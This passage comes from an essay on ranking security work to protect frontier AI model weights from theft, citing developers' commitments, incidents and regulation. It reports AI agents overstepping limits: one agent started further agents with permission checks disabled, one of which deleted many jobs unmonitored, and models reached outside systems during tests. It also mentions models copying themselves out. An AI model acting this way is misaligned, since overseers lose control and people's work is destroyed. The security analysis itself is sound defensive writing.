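- The limit has to cover all the servers together. If 1,000 servers each held a copy and could each send 1 gigabyte a day, an intruder who controlled them all could take the whole terabyte in a day.
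- Customers' answers have to get out. A gigabyte holds about 200,000 answers of 5 kilobytes each, and a popular service sends far more than that. The developer therefore needs a separate, higher limit for answers, and has to check that nobody is hiding pieces of the model in them.
- A thief may be able to compress the weights. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would cut the 1,000 days to 250, at some cost in quality.

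Measures that stop theft after entry may deserve money before further entry controls, because they do not depend on guessing which route an attacker will choose. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of letting an attacker reach the weights, the chance that at least one works is about 41%. Closing one route completely reduces it to 34%. A measure that stops half of all thefts after entry reduces the chance of losing the weights to about 20%, and it also works against routes that nobody had thought of. CISA saw blocked connections at some SolarWinds customers, which is evidence for this kind of control. However, those firewalls blocked a back door's instructions and did not have to stop a large file from leaving.

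The same limits would also make it harder for an AI model to copy itself out of the developer's systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) counts models "hacking out" of Anthropic's systems among the risks the company now has to handle.

Limits on how much data can leave a system do little to protect a training method that fits on one page, and they do not stop an intruder from tampering with a model in place. They also depend on basic security, since someone with a stolen administrator account might raise the limit. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a limit against a skilled thief.

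### What should come first?

The weakest-link example favours starting with the basics, as Anthropic chose to do in the spring of 2026. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic argues that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" and therefore requires getting many small things right. The company moved its deadline for the first phase of a study of isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on a long list of ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

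A developer that put off other security work until it had finished the basics would never start that work, because no organisation finishes the basics. Microsoft's security programme, for example, was still unfinished after more than two and a half years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that organisations which may eventually need the highest levels of protection plan the slow items now, including buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. In an emergency, a developer can hire more engineers faster than it can get a secure building, which takes more than a month. Böhme and Moore's model offers some support, because in it a moderately uncertain defender invests more in advance when its defences have large upfront costs that it cannot recover.

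One objection is that slow projects compete for the same engineers and may still finish too late. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist. This argues more against building than against planning, which needs few people. Anthropic continued planning. Its *Previous goals* reports that by the autumn the company had built a prototype of its main work under extreme security, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, but had not focused on the matching physical security. In October it added the physical security of its data centres to its goals for July 2027, so its order is now closer to the one Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend.

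A developer could also justify dealing with insiders first, since even an amateur may be able to exploit a company's staff. An insider is already past the entry controls, and an outsider using an employee's account looks much like an insider, so limits on what staff can do hinder both. Such limits can also hinder AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made it start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because of the deletion.

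But insider controls depend on basic hygiene. Monitoring would have revealed little about individuals at the CIA while they shared administrator passwords, and an attacker who can buy a password for $10,000 doesn't need to bribe anyone. Among the insider controls, two-person approval can start early because it doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's loyalty, whereas screening and monitoring staff takes longer and produces false accusations.

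Others would design for state attackers from the start. States have the most reason to want the weights and to keep a theft secret, and a network is hard to isolate once thousands of people depend on its connections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, comes close to this position in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends protection at roughly RAND's level 4 once AI could replace a developer's research staff or substitute for the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons. For automated research, it also recommends controls against malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

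Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused to meet such standards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, though that does not make it wrong. But it concerns how much security one company should take on alone, and has little bearing on which work should come first. The weakest-link example is an objection only to a developer that buys expensive defences instead of the basics, because a sensible design against state attackers includes the basics.

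### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers its commitments leave out. It protects its most capable models under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's level 3. The company introduced this protection in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Its February 2026 risk report defines the aim as strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights. Anthropic excludes three groups:

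- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders"

The third exclusion is broader than it sounds because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count, since the definition doesn't depend on skill. Until May 2025, the company had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the example, its commitment would cover most attackers who used the password or the published flaw, but not an insider with access or a state using a chain of zero-days.

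Several of the ten controls in Anthropic's February report work against any attacker, including those it excludes. They include two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the user has valid credentials. Privileged users of its cloud systems must log in again every hour. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists the same kinds of controls and keeps the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet withstand the excluded attackers.

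The company has since spent heavily on both hygiene and loss limits. In April 2026 it began a company-wide effort to harden its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, retired old infrastructure settings and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

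On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly had internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that the spring's work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, where it had relied largely on one layer of defence. Although no outside attacker was involved, this resembles Böhme and Moore's model. The company had put a large effort into strengthening the systems it was thinking about, and it learned from the failure where to work next.

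OpenAI's public documents give less detail about the order of its security work. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the required safeguards depend on what a model can do. At "High" capability, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it releases the model, and at "Critical" capability it must also do so during development. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists encrypted weights, MFA and approval by several people among the company's controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026 and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did much of this work after an incident had shown that it was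 needed.

OpenAI's practical limit is probably close to the one Anthropic states, since the security reviews reported in December 2026 rated the two companies similarly. In 2025, Google DeepMind claimed to have reached RAND's level 2, which also does not cover attacks by insiders.

### What the law requires

California and the EU both have rules that apply to the leading developers' security plans. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a published safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, asks for a public summary of how a developer handles systemic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both documents. It says that the California document sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and that the European one also explains how the company ensures "adequate cybersecurity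 protection" for the models covered. OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. New York has a similar publication rule, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The companies describe these mainly as duties to have a plan and explain it. A word like "adequate" does not specify whether a developer should prepare for a criminal gang or an intelligence agency, or whether it should buy security keys before it vets its staff. Publication still has some value because outsiders can compare a company's promises with what later goes wrong.

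Anthropic (2026) has proposed legal duties that would treat any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A requirement to report such incidents promptly would make it harder for developers to hide a theft they know about, but it wouldn't help with one they never notice.

### A ranked list

The order below is for a developer of closed frontier models that is a target for both criminals and states. It assumes the developer already has ordinary security with some gaps, and is shorter of engineers' time than of money. It treats theft of the weights as the worst loss because it is irreversible. A developer that publishes its weights can skip the measures that keep them secret, and one whose training methods are worth more than its current model should move the fifth item up to second place. When two items need the same engineers, the higher one takes priority.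 Otherwise, work on a lower item can begin before a higher one is complete.

1. Find every copy of the weights and every account, machine and supplier that can reach them, and apply the basics there without exceptions. That means security keys for every login, urgent updates within days and no forgotten accounts. This closes the cheapest routes and protects the controls in the rest of the list from being switched off.
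2. Limit what any intruder can take. Delete unneeded copies, require two people to approve access, block outgoing connections by default and cap the total that can leave.
3. Keep logs for well over a year where ordinary administrators cannot alter them, and have someone on call at all hours with the authority to cut off access. A cap on outgoing data only buys time for these people to act.
4. Give a small team the job of planning secure buildings, staff vetting and trusted hardware. This needs few engineers, so it should start immediately despite its rank.
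5. Extend the basics to the rest of the company, divide sensitive research into compartments and set up an insider-threat programme. These steps protect ideas as well as weights, but they affect many more people and take longer to get right.
6. Build isolated networks and the other defences against a state's top-priority operations, starting with the servers that hold the most capable model. They come last because they cost the most and achieve little while cheaper routes are open. If a state is already trying to steal the weights, the developer will have to begin building them long before it has finished the fifth item.
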